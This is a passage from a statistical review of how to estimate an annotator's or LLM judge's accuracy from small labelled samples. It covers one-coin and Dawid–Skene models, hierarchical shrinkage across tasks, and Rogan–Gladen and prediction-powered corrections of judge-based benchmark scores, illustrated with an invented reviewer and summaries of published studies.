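Liu and colleagues had another reason for adding a prior. When EM has to infer the labels, an annotator's estimated accuracy stays at 0 or 1 once it gets there, much as patient 36 in the anaesthetists' data became stuck in one category. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using the mean of the posterior in the M-step instead of its peak. Gao and Zhou keep each accuracy slightly away from 0 and 1 while the algorithm runs.

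### How many labelled items

The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many labelled items. The next table shows how many items are needed for a 95% Wilson interval of a given width.

| Agreement rate | Total width 0.20 | Total width 0.10 | Total width 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60 | 245 | 682 |
| 0.88 | 42 | 164 | 453 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 83 | 215 |

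Task C has 40 items, so it can give only a rough idea of the reviewer's accuracy. A developer would need more than the 453 items in the last column to distinguish an accuracy of 0.88 from one of 0.85.

These numbers assume that the labelled items are a random sample of the items the developer cares about. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (Meir, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption for items an auditor has checked. The share of matches on those items is then an unbiased estimate of a worker's accuracy, but auditing is expensive and the estimate often rests on few items or none. Even a large sample can be misleading if it isn't random. For example, the agreement rate on the 96 labelled items in the partly reviewed version of task A is 0.85, against 0.88 in the full data, because rejections are over-represented among the labelled items.

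### What the single number hides

The one-coin model assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad items. This reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.70, so its agreement rate depends on the mix of labels. The rate would fall from 0.88 to 0.76 if only 25% of the items deserved approval. The posterior interval for task A, 0.83 to 0.92, does not contain 0.76 because it covers only sampling error for the mix of labels in the data. More labelled items from task A would narrow the interval around 0.88. The interval is still correct for new items with the same mix. Each randomly chosen item has an 88% chance of being a match, however the errors are split between good and bad items, so the number of matches is binomial even though the one-coin model is wrong.

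The model's estimates are worse for individual verdicts. With an accuracy of 0.88 and a prevalence of 0.75, Bayes' rule gives a 4% chance that an approved item should have been rejected, but 15 of the 156 approvals in task A (10%) were wrong. If a developer applied the same 0.88 to a task where only 25% of items deserve approval, the model would estimate that 29% of approvals were wrong. Using the reviewer's real error rates, the estimate would be 49%.

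Rare classes make the problem worse. Walter and Irwig estimated that their first X-ray reader missed 23.5% of the men with pleural thickening. By the same estimates, this reader classified about 98% of all the men correctly, because about 95% had no thickening. A one-coin model with an accuracy of 0.98 would imply that the reader missed only 2% of the men with thickening.

The problem remains even when classes are balanced, as an example from Meir and colleagues shows. Two labels, A and B, are equally common. One type of worker always recognises A and guesses on B, while the other always recognises B and guesses on A. Both have an accuracy of 0.75. But when a worker of the first type answers B, the answer is certainly right, while an answer of A is right only two times in three. The one-coin model would give every answer from either type a 0.75 probability of being right.

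Experiments on real crowds support the same conclusion, but not conclusively. Zhang and colleagues compared methods for recovering the true labels on three binary datasets, including one of bird images and one on whether one sentence follows from another. On the bird images, two methods built on the one-coin model got 27.8% of the labels wrong, compared with 11.1% for the full Dawid–Skene model started from majority vote and 24.1% for majority vote alone. A third one-coin method matched the full model on the bird images but got 39.8% of the sentence labels wrong, compared with 7.1% for the full model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the one-coin methods rest on idealised assumptions that real data do not meet. However, those methods also used different fitting algorithms from the full model, and the comparison did not include a one-coin model fitted by EM, so the results cannot show how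 much of the extra error came from assuming a single accuracy.

### When one accuracy is enough

With known labels, a developer can check the one-coin assumption directly. Giving the reviewer two coins, each with a uniform prior, produces separate Beta posteriors for sensitivity and specificity. On task A, their 95% intervals are 0.89 to 0.97 and 0.56 to 0.81, which do not overlap. A likelihood-ratio test also compares the two models, using twice the difference between their maximum log-likelihoods. If one accuracy were enough, this statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of datasets. It is 17.6 for task A, so one coin clearly does not fit. The statistic grows in proportion to the number of items, and 40 items with the same error rates would give about 3.5. A difference of this size could therefore easily go unnoticed on a task as small as C.

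Adding a second coin requires more labeled items because each error rate has to be estimated from items in its own class. For an interval of width 0.10 around a specificity of 0.70, the developer needs about 320 items that truly deserve rejection. If a quarter of all items deserve rejection, the reference agent has to label about 1,280 items to find that many. An interval of the same width around the agreement rate requires 164 labeled items.

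With very few labels, the agreement rate can be a better estimate of specificity than the sample specificity. Suppose that the developer has n labelled items with the same mix as task A. The sample specificity is unbiased but has a variance of about 0.70 × 0.30/(0.25n), or 0.84/n. The agreement rate has a much smaller variance, 0.106/n, but is too high by 0.18 on average. Its mean squared error, the variance plus the squared bias, is lower than that of the sample specificity only when n is below about 23. If the sensitivity were 0.90 and the specificity 0.82, the agreement rate would again be 0.88, but its bias would be only 0.06, and it would be the better estimate up to about 135 items.

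A single accuracy is therefore a reasonable choice when the two error rates are close, or when there are only a dozen or two labelled items. It also suits multiple-choice questions, where the letters A to D are arbitrary, so there is little reason for accuracy to depend on which one is correct. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) applied a one-coin model with a Beta prior to 13 LLM agents answering questions of this kind. On three of the paper's benchmarks, using 20 labelled questions to pick the most accurate agent gave better answers than any method that combined the agents' votes.

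An agent that gets 16 of 20 questions right has a Wilson interval from 0.58 to 0.92, which is wide. But on MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, the six agents built on one model had accuracies between 0.43 and 0.49, and the four built on another had accuracies between 0.76 and 0.83. Twenty questions are usually enough to separate those two groups. They would often fail to identify the best agent within the better group, but a wrong choice there would lower accuracy by at most 0.07.

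For a judge that approves or rejects, a separate accuracy for each class is worth estimating once each class has enough items to give a useful interval, and sooner if the prevalence is likely to change or one kind of error matters much more than the other. The full confusion matrix adds information only with three or more classes, and is useful when it matters which wrong answer the judge gives. On a five-point quality scale, being off by one grade is a different problem from giving top marks to the worst work, but the one-coin model treats both errors as equally likely. Estimating how often a judge makes each specific error takes a lot of data. If a judge makes a particular error on 5% of the items in a class, there is more than a one-in-three chance that a sample of 20 items from that class will contain no example of it.

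## Hierarchical models since 2011: shrinking noisy estimates across annotators and tasks

When one annotator or task has few labelled items, developers usually have samples from other annotators or tasks, which a hierarchical model can use. The model treats the accuracies of several annotators, or of one annotator on several tasks, as draws from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution along with the accuracies. Each estimate moves from its own raw rate towards the group average, and moves further if it rests on fewer items. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The approach is also called partial pooling, because it lies between estimating each accuracy from its own items alone (no pooling) and assuming that all the accuracies are equal (complete pooling).

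### Carpenter's model for search results

Carpenter built a model of this kind for TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the data, 762 crowd workers judged whether documents were relevant to 100 search queries. They gave 89,624 labels to 19,033 pairs of query and document, and NIST supplied reference labels for 2,275 of the pairs. Among the 16 workers whose estimates Carpenter plots, one gave 5 labels and another gave 7,438.

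Every topic in the model has its own prevalence of relevant documents, and every worker has a sensitivity and a specificity. Carpenter's addition to Dawid and Skene is a Beta distribution over each of these three groups of parameters. For the topics it is

prevalence of topic t follows Beta(φκ, (1 − φ)κ)

The workers' sensitivities and specificities have the same form, each with its own φ and κ. Here φ is the group's average and κ measures how alike its members are. κ works like a count of imaginary items, so a prior with φ = 0.85 and κ = 20 has the same effect on an estimated accuracy as 20 extra items, 17 of them correct. The model uses the data to estimate φ, κ and the labels that NIST did not supply.

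In the fitted model, workers differed much more in specificity than in sensitivity, so the sensitivities shrank more strongly towards their average. Of the two most prolific workers among the 16 plotted, one always answered "irrelevant" and the other always answered "relevant". Such answers don't change the estimated probability of relevance, however many there are. Carpenter reports no scores against the labels that NIST held back for the evaluation, so the paper shows that one can fit a model of this size, but not whether the hierarchical priors improved the inferred labels.

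### Pooled, unpooled and partly pooled

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter analyzed a large crowdsourcing study without a hierarchical prior. They paid 228 workers to choose the dictionary sense of 45 words, with about 1,000 sentences for most words and 20 to 25 labels per sentence. They fitted the ordinary Dawid–Skene model and added only a fraction of a count to each cell, which keeps the estimates defined when a worker has never seen a particular sense.

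For 42 of the 45 words, the model gave one sense a probability above 0.99 in 80% of the sentences, even though trained annotators had agreed poorly on many of these words. With so many labels per sentence, such high probabilities depend heavily on the assumption that workers err independently. Workers were usually more accurate on frequent senses. For the verb "add", their average accuracy was 0.90 on the first sense and 0.19 on the seventh. Pooling would probably matter most for rare senses, but the paper doesn't test it and only mentions a hierarchical model as a more general approach.

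*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) fitted six models to four datasets. Three of the models differ mainly in how they pool information across annotators. The pooled model gives all annotators the same confusion matrix. The unpooled model is Dawid and Skene's, with a fixed uniform prior. The partly pooled model draws each annotator's matrix from a common distribution. The datasets cover word senses, whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), the order of events, and how phrases refer to earlier text. The last dataset comes from the online game Phrase Detectives.

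| | Word senses | Entailment | Event order | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 177 | 800 | 462 | 5,892 |
| Annotators | 34 | 164 | 76 | 294 |
| Median labels per annotator | 20 | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| Accuracy of inferred labels: pooled | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy: unpooled | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy: partly pooled | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Predictive score: pooled | −0.75 | −5.93 | −5.84 | −4.67 |
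| Predictive score: unpooled | −1.19 | −4.98 | −2.61 | −2.99 |
| Predictive score: partly pooled | −0.63 | −4.71 | −2.62 | −3.02 |

The predictive score is the log probability per item that a fitted model gives to held-out labels, so values nearer to zero are better. For Phrase Detectives, the score leaves out annotators with fewer than five labels.

Complete pooling is usually the worst choice. It does well only on word senses, where nearly all the annotators were more than 95% accurate and differed little. On that small dataset, the unpooled model overfits and partial pooling predicts best. Paun and colleagues conclude that partly pooled models have the best predictive accuracy, but the plain Dawid–Skene model slightly outperforms its hierarchical version on event order and Phrase Detectives. On entailment, the difference in accuracy between 0.92 and 0.93 is not statistically significant.

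The Phrase Detectives result is the most instructive, because partial pooling clearly did worse there than no pooling. The correlation between the annotators' estimated and actual accuracies also fell, from 0.88 without pooling to 0.76 with it. Paun and colleagues attribute this to differences among the players. A few very good players made most of the annotations and many much weaker ones made the rest, but the hierarchical prior assumes a single population. They suggest a prior with more than one peak but did not try it.

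### From many annotators to one judge on many tasks

These models borrow information across annotators, so the estimate for a worker with five labels draws partly on data from other workers. A developer checking a single AI judge has no other annotators to borrow from, but does have several tasks and can borrow across those instead. Carpenter's model, by contrast, pools tasks completely, giving each worker one sensitivity and one specificity for all 100 topics and letting only the prevalence vary by topic.

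Current evaluations of LLM judges tend to either report each task separately or pool all tasks into one figure. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotypes in model output, reports the judge's kappa separately for each of three tasks, using 50 responses per task labeled by two authors. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, checked its judge on 300 answers, 50 from each subset, and reports a single confusion matrix and an accuracy of 92.67%. Separate figures would have been imprecise, since an accuracy of 0.92 on 50 items has a 95% interval from 0.81 to 0.97, but the single figure could hide a subset on which the judge does much worse.

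Partial pooling over tasks needs only a small change to the one-coin model. Let task t have n_t items with reference labels, of which the judge matches c_t, and let a_t be the judge's accuracy on that task. The accuracies come from a common distribution:

a_t follows Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ)

so μ is the judge's average accuracy over tasks, and κ is larger when the tasks are more alike. The density of this prior is proportional to

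a_t^(μκ − 1) × (1 − a_t)^((1 − μ)κ − 1)

Multiplying it by the binomial likelihood from the previous section adds c_t to the first exponent and n_t − c_t to the second, which gives another Beta distribution:

a_t, given the data, follows Beta(c_t + μκ, n_t − c_t + (1 − μ)κ)

posterior mean = (c_t + μκ)/(n_t + κ)

The Beta posteriors for a single task in the previous section are the special case μ = 0.5 and κ = 2. We can write the posterior mean as a weighted average of the task's own agreement rate and μ, with weight n_t/(n_t + κ) on the agreement rate. For a task with κ items, the posterior mean is therefore halfway between the two.

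For the invented reviewer, let μ be 0.85, the pooled agreement rate, and let κ be 20.

| Task | Matches | Agreement rate | Weight on own rate | Shrunk estimate | 95% posterior interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 176 of 200 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.877 | 0.83–0.92 |
| B | 96 of 120 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.807 | 0.74–0.87 |
| C | 34 of 40 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.850 | 0.75–0.93 |
| D | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.906 | 0.79–0.98 |
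| E | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.760 | 0.58–0.90 |

The estimates for tasks A and B hardly change, and task C is already at the average. The perfect score on task D becomes 0.906, which seems reasonable for 12 items. Task E moves from 0.40 to 0.76 because the estimate combines its 5 real items with 20 imaginary ones. Task E's estimate depends heavily on κ. It would be (2 + 4.25)/10, or 0.625, with κ = 5, and (2 + 85)/105, or 0.829, with κ = 100. Setting κ = 5 means that accuracy varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.15, while κ = 20 means 0.08 and κ = 100 means 0.04.

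The model assumes that, before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect the judge to do better on one particular task than on another. Agreement rates can violate this assumption because they depend on each task's mix of labels, so two tasks can have very different rates even if the judge behaves identically on both.

It is therefore safer to apply the model to sensitivity and specificity separately, counting c_t and n_t within one class at a time. Shrinkage then matters more, because each class has fewer items than the whole task. If developers use these per-task error rates to correct a benchmark score, any error in the shrinkage carries over to the corrected score.

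### How strongly to shrink

The table above assumed κ = 20. In practice, both μ and κ have to be estimated from the data, and maximising jointly over μ, κ and all the accuracies does not work. Carpenter warns that in simple hierarchical models the likelihood tends to infinity as the variance between members of the group goes to zero. In the five-task example, setting every accuracy equal to μ and then raising κ would increase the likelihood without limit.

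The remedy is to average over the unknown accuracies first. The probability of a task's count then depends only on μ and κ, and follows the beta-binomial distribution:

P(c_t) = C(n_t, c_t) × B(c_t + μκ, n_t − c_t + (1 − μ)κ) / B(μκ, (1 − μ)κ)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n, and B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density integrate to 1. The product of these probabilities over the tasks is called the marginal likelihood. Empirical Bayes chooses the μ and κ that maximise it and puts them into the formula for the posterior mean. Full Bayes gives μ and κ priors of their own and averages over all their plausible values, so the intervals for the tasks also reflect the uncertainty about κ. Paun and colleagues chose full Bayes for their comparison, partly because hierarchical models need custom solutions when one fits them by classical methods.

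For the reviewer, the marginal likelihood is highest at a κ of about 150, but this is weak evidence for that value, as the next table shows. For each κ, it gives the best-fitting μ, how far the log-likelihood falls below its peak, and the resulting estimate for task E.

| κ | Best μ | Log-likelihood below peak | Estimate for task E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
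| 150 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Infinite (complete pooling) | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.85 |

A 95% confidence interval for κ conventionally includes every value whose log-likelihood is less than 1.92 below the peak. All four values in the table meet this condition, so the data are compatible with anything from no variation in the judge's accuracy between tasks to wide variation. Depending on κ, the estimate for task E could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.85.

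A fully Bayesian model has the same problem, because the prior determines the estimate when there is too little data to outweigh it. Carpenter's prior for κ slightly favours low counts when there are hundreds of workers, but it puts 91% of its probability on values below 5. With the same priors, the estimate for task E would fall between 0.5 and 0.6. A developer who reports a shrunk estimate from a few tasks should therefore repeat the calculation with several values of κ.

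More items per task would help only up to a point, because κ describes variation between tasks and there are only five tasks. Even if we knew all five accuracies exactly, the standard error of their estimated variance would be about 70% of the variance, assuming a roughly normal distribution. With 50 tasks it would be about 20%. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), which concerns regression and not judges, has a simulation with only two groups. Intervals designed to cover the truth 90% of the time did so when the model was given the true variation between groups. When the model estimated that variation, coverage fell from 86% with one draw per group to 68% with ten.

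### When the judge really does fail on a task

Shrinkage lowers the total error over many tasks. Suppose accuracies follow the distribution with μ = 0.85 and κ = 20. For tasks with five items, the raw agreement rate has a root-mean-square error of 0.156, compared with 0.070 for the shrunk estimate. For tasks with 200 items, shrinkage only reduces the error from 0.025 to 0.023.

Shrinkage does not guarantee a better estimate on any particular task. If the reviewer's true accuracy on task E is 0.40, the typical error is 0.22 for the raw rate and 0.36 for the shrunk estimate. With five items and these settings, shrinkage helps only if the true accuracy is between 0.58 and 0.96.

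The tasks outside that range may be the ones the check was meant to find. A developer who uses the reviewer wherever its estimated accuracy is at least 0.75 would use it on task E, where the shrunk estimate is 0.76 even though the reviewer was wrong on three of five items. The probability that its accuracy there exceeds 0.80 rises from 0.02 under a uniform prior to 0.34 with shrinkage. More data would outweigh the prior only slowly. If the reviewer went on matching 40% of the time, the estimate would not drop below 0.60 until task E had more than 25 items, or below 0.50 until it had more than 70. In Phrase Detectives, the weak majority appears to have distorted the estimates for a few very good players. In the same way, a judge's good performance on most tasks could distort the estimate for the one it is bad at.

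Raw rates can also mislead, however. Suppose a judge has an accuracy of exactly 0.85 on each of 20 tasks, and each task has five labelled items. The chance that at least one task shows two matches or fewer is about 42%, so developers who investigated every such score would often be investigating random variation. For the reviewer, the prior with μ = 0.85 and κ = 20 gives a probability of about 4% to two matches or fewer on a five-item task. Task E's score is therefore suspicious, but far from proof of failure.

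One way to protect such a task is to shrink its estimate towards the average for similar tasks. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters scored people's work on several tasks. Agreement, both between the judge and the humans and among the humans, was highest on image generation, the only task with an external target to compare against, and lower on two open-ended tasks. It would make sense to give open-ended tasks their own μ. If the reviewer averages 0.65 on tasks like task E, the estimate for task E becomes (2 + 13)/25, or 0.60.

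Estimates can also be shrunk toward the predictions of a regression on covariates (measured features of the task, such as language or length), which makes finer distinctions than group averages do. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) extends this to the general problem of estimating many averages at once, shrinking each estimate toward machine-learning predictions for that problem. These methods need enough tasks to estimate the group averages or regression coefficients. Developers must also choose the groups before they look at the results, because putting task E in its own group after it scored badly would undo the pooling.

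Another option is a prior with heavier tails, which allows for an occasional task that is unlike the rest. Suppose we give each task a 10% chance of being an exception whose accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, and otherwise keep the Beta distribution with μ = 0.85 and κ = 20. After two matches out of five, the probability that task E is an exception is 0.34, and its estimated accuracy is 0.65. The estimate for task D barely changes. The choice of prior matters much more with more data. With 10 matches out of 25, the estimate for task E is 0.43 under the heavier-tailed prior and 0.60 under the ordinary one. The 10% is another assumption that we cannot check with only five tasks.

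*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combines the ratings of several LLM judges using a heavy-tailed prior called the horseshoe, which pulls the influence of uninformative judges towards zero and leaves that of informative ones nearly untouched. On random sets of 50 news summaries, the combined ratings had a rank correlation of 0.550 with human ratings, against 0.529 for Dawid–Skene. On all 1,600 summaries, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.556 and 0.555. These results support using such priors across tasks only indirectly, because the model applies shrinkage to judges rather than tasks and uses no human labels. Unlike Dawid–Skene, it also treats the ratings as an ordered scale, so the prior may not explain the gain.

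The simplest protection is to print the raw counts beside the shrunk estimates. A reader who sees "0.76 (2 of 5 matched)" can tell that the estimate comes mostly from other tasks. It would be better still for the reference agent to label 20 more items from task E. If the reviewer matched 10 of all 25 items, the Wilson interval would run from 0.23 to 0.59, and no reasonable prior would make the reviewer look acceptable. Shrinkage is most useful when extra labels can't be obtained, or when there are too many small tasks to label more items for each.

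### Uses with LLM judges

Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, borrow information between datasets to estimate how often an ensemble of LLM judges reaches the wrong majority verdict. They model the number of correct judges on an item as a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, one for easy items and one for hard ones. They fit this mixture to only 10 labelled items from a new dataset, then average its parameters with those from other datasets of the same general type. A dataset gets more weight if its text resembles the new dataset's and if it has more labelled items.

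The results are mixed. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and the actual error rate over 11 datasets, in percentage points.

| Judge model | 10 labels alone | With transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.81 | 11.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 12.91 | 11.15 |
| InternLM-2.5-20B | 11.41 | 10.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.01 | 13.62 |
| GPT-4 | 13.21 | 13.12 |

For GPT-3.5, the average gap is higher with transfer, although Qu and colleagues write that it is consistently lower. Transfer helped in 38 of the 55 combinations of model and dataset and hurt in the other 17. For the Llama ensemble on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it cut the gap from 15.30 to 3.37. For GPT-3.5 on HalluDial, a dataset for detecting made-up claims in dialogue, it raised the gap from 16.62 to 23.79.

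The transfer weights may explain some of the failures. They depend on how similar the texts are, but datasets with similar text can differ greatly in how hard they are to judge. A hierarchical model instead bases the amount of shrinkage on the observed variation in the judge's accuracy across tasks. The transfer weights also grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, so a closely matching dataset with 1,000 labels counts up to three times as much as the 10 labels from the dataset of interest.

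*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) comes closest to the model for one judge and several tasks. The judge gives scores on a continuous scale from 1 to 5, and for each rubric (a set of marking criteria) the model fits a straight line from the judge's score to the reference score. The intercepts and slopes for the rubrics come from common normal distributions, so the estimates for a new rubric with only five labelled examples can also use data from the other rubrics.

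The experiments do not test this borrowing. They use a single rubric, an artificial judge with a known bias, and GPT-4's scores in place of human ones. With 100 labelled examples, the correction reduced the judge's average bias from 0.71 points to within 0.08 of zero. Morandi also proposes treating a slope below about 0.3 as a warning that the judge no longer tracks human judgements of quality on that rubric. Pooling would delay this warning on a rubric with few labels, because it shrinks the slopes towards the average too.

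Other Bayesian work on LLM judges addresses different questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives each human rater a confusion matrix and each LLM judge a bias towards answers in a particular position, with these parameters shared across a stream of comparisons. *Skewed Score* (2025) uses regression models to estimate how far an automatic grader's scores differ from a human's and whether the grader favours its own model's output. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) mentions a Bayesian Dawid–Skene model that Gao and colleagues published in 2024 for calibrating LLM evaluators. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies a beta-binomial model to repeated calls to one judge, where the variation is between items, not tasks.

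The parts of this approach are well established, but no published study seems to fit the beta-binomial model to one LLM judge's agreement with reference labels across a range of tasks. Anyone with many well-labelled tasks could test this fairly easily by hiding all but five or ten labels per task, computing the raw, pooled and shrunk estimates from the rest, and comparing each with the agreement rate on the hidden labels. The result for the worst few tasks would be worth reporting separately, since an improvement on average could hide a loss there.

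## One LLM judge checked against human labels, 2025 and 2026

Developers who score a model with an LLM judge usually combine a small, human-labeled calibration set with a much larger set that has only the judge's verdicts. They want to estimate the share of items in the large set that deserve approval, such as a chatbot's accuracy or its rate of safe answers.

This is a two-class Dawid–Skene model with one annotator and some known labels. It has three parameters: the judge's sensitivity q1, its specificity q0, and the prevalence π, which is now the quantity of interest. The verdicts alone give only the judge's approval rate p, and one frequency cannot determine three parameters. The calibration set supplies the missing information about q1 and q0. For this design, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same partly labelled likelihood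 as the section on the 1979 model.

### The raw score and the Rogan–Gladen correction

Many evaluations simply report p as the model's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first released in November 2025, explain why this is biased. The judge approves some good items and some bad ones:

p = π × q1 + (1 − π) × (1 − q0)

For the invented reviewer from task A, with q1 = 0.94 and q0 = 0.70, this is p = 0.64π + 0.30. If half the items deserve approval, the reviewer approves 62% of all items. If 20% do, it approves 43%, and if 95% do, it approves 91%. False approvals and false rejections cancel only at π = 0.83. The raw score is too high when π is below that value and too low when π is above it. Raw scores also understate differences between models, so a true difference of 0.10 appears as 0.064.

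Solving the equation for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

If the reviewer approves 80% of a new set of items, the corrected score is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.50/0.64, or 0.78. The correction is small because 0.78 is close to the point where the reviewer's two kinds of error cancel. An approval rate of 60% gives a corrected score of 0.47. The Dawid–Skene model gave the same result earlier when the new items had their own prevalence, and the two methods agree whenever the corrected score is between 0 and 1. If the approval rate is below 30%, the formula gives a negative number, which Lee and colleagues replace with 0.

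With more than two classes, the correction uses the inverse of the judge's confusion matrix instead of a division. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible grades and a judge that avoided extreme grades. The true grade was "weak accept" for 250 papers. The judge gave that grade to 312 on average, and the correction lowered the estimate to 265 using 200 calibration items. The corrected counts varied about five times as much between simulations as the raw ones.

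### How uncertain the corrected score is

A corrected score has two sources of sampling error, because p comes from a finite set of verdicts and the error rates come from a finite calibration set. Let n be the number of items with only a verdict, and let m1 and m0 be the numbers of calibration items that truly deserve approval and rejection. The approximate variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + π² q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

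Suppose the reviewer's 80% approval rate comes from 1,000 items and task A is the calibration set, with m1 = 150 and m0 = 50. The corrected score is then 0.78 ± 0.074. Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which improves the interval in small samples and here gives 0.70 to 0.86. The verdicts on the 1,000 items account for only about a quarter of the variance, so even an unlimited number of such items would leave a margin of ±0.064.

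In 10,000 simulated datasets for each of 21 true scores, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few of the 21 values. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and the standard error grows quickly as J approaches 0. In the table, the true score is still 0.78 and the sample sizes are the same as above.

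| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Standard error of corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

With the judge in the last row, the interval would cover every possible score.

Correction can also make an estimate worse when the judge is fairly good. If the true score is 0.78, the judge's raw score has a bias of 0.02 and a typical total error of 0.023, while the corrected score has a typical total error of 0.038. But a developer could not know in advance that the raw score would be more accurate, and if the true score were 0.50, the raw score would be off by 0.12.

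The choice of calibration items matters too. When both error rates are low, the interval is shortest if

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0)/(1 − q1))

With p = 0.80 this ratio is 0.56, so 200 labels should split into about 128 good items and 72 bad ones. Using that split instead of 150 and 50 would hardly change the interval. If the reviewer approved only 40% of the new items, the rule would give 154 bad items and 46 good ones, and the calibration part of the margin would shrink from ±0.17 to ±0.10. To apply the rule, Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, for example, ten items of each class. Developers do not know an item's class until someone labels it. Picking extra items from the judge's rejections is not a safe shortcut, because it distorts the simple counts, as it did in the partly reviewed version of task A.

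### The correction on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Lee and colleagues treated the votes as the truth and estimated how often each of six older models won. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and a random 10% of the votes served as the calibration set. Over 100 random splits, the raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of the splits.

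Those intervals were wide, though, with average lengths between 0.18 and 0.27. The top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, had win rates of 0.850 and 0.786, which were too close for the intervals to separate. The next table shows how often each judge's scores ranked all six models correctly.

| Judge | Calibration share | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
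| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

With GPT-4.1, the raw scores already put the models in the right order most of the time, and correcting them from a small calibration set mainly added noise. The correction helped only with a larger calibration set, so applying it automatically seems unwise when deciding which model is better.

### Correcting the score without modelling the judge

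Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the judge's average error directly, without separating false approvals from false rejections:

PPI estimate = approval rate on new items + (share of good items − approval rate in the calibration set)

On task A, 75% of items deserved approval and the judge approved 78%, so its scores were 0.03 too high. Subtracting this from 0.80 gives 0.77. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the verdicts only as far as they help:

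PPI++ estimate = share of good items in the calibration set + λ × (approval rate on new items − approval rate in the calibration set)

The weight λ is chosen to minimise the variance, so it is close to 0 for a judge whose verdicts are nearly unrelated to the labels. The table compares the methods on the example, assuming that task A is a random sample from the same population as the 1,000 new items.

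| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.75 | ±0.060 |
| Raw approval rate | 0.80 | ±0.025, ignoring bias |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.78 | ±0.074 |
| PPI | 0.77 | ±0.054 |
| PPI++ | 0.76 | ±0.048 |

The Rogan–Gladen margin is wider than the one from the human labels alone because the method uses only the error rates from the calibration set. It doesn't use the share of good items in that set, 75%, which is useful information if the new items come from the same source. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen in this setting. They also prove that, for yes/no labels, PPI++ with the best weight and the joint maximum likelihood estimate both reach the smallest possible variance.

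In the example, PPI++ and maximum likelihood give exactly the same estimate. On task A, 141 of 156 approvals and 9 of 44 rejections were in fact good items. Maximum likelihood with a single prevalence counts each new approval as 141/156 of a good item and each new rejection as 9/44. That gives 914 good items out of 1,200, or 0.76. So for binary verdicts, an analyst who uses PPI++ to avoid modelling the judge is in effect fitting a Dawid–Skene model with one annotator.

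The methods rank differently when the new items have a different mix of good and bad from the calibration set. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 and a test set in which half the answers were correct. They varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 0.25 to 0.75. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, but PPI did not. The PPI formula gives a bias of −0.10 when the calibration share is 0.25 and +0.10 when it is 0.75. In the invented example, if the reviewer approves 60% of the new items and its error rates have not changed, PPI estimates the share of good items as 0.57 when the true share is 0.47.

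### How many human labels a judge can save

PPI++ needs human labels for the model being scored, so its benefit is that it needs fewer of them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, derive how many fewer. Let ρ be the correlation between verdicts and labels. Even with an unlimited number of verdicts, no unbiased estimator that treats the judge as a black box can do better than multiplying the number of human labels by

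1/(1 − ρ²)

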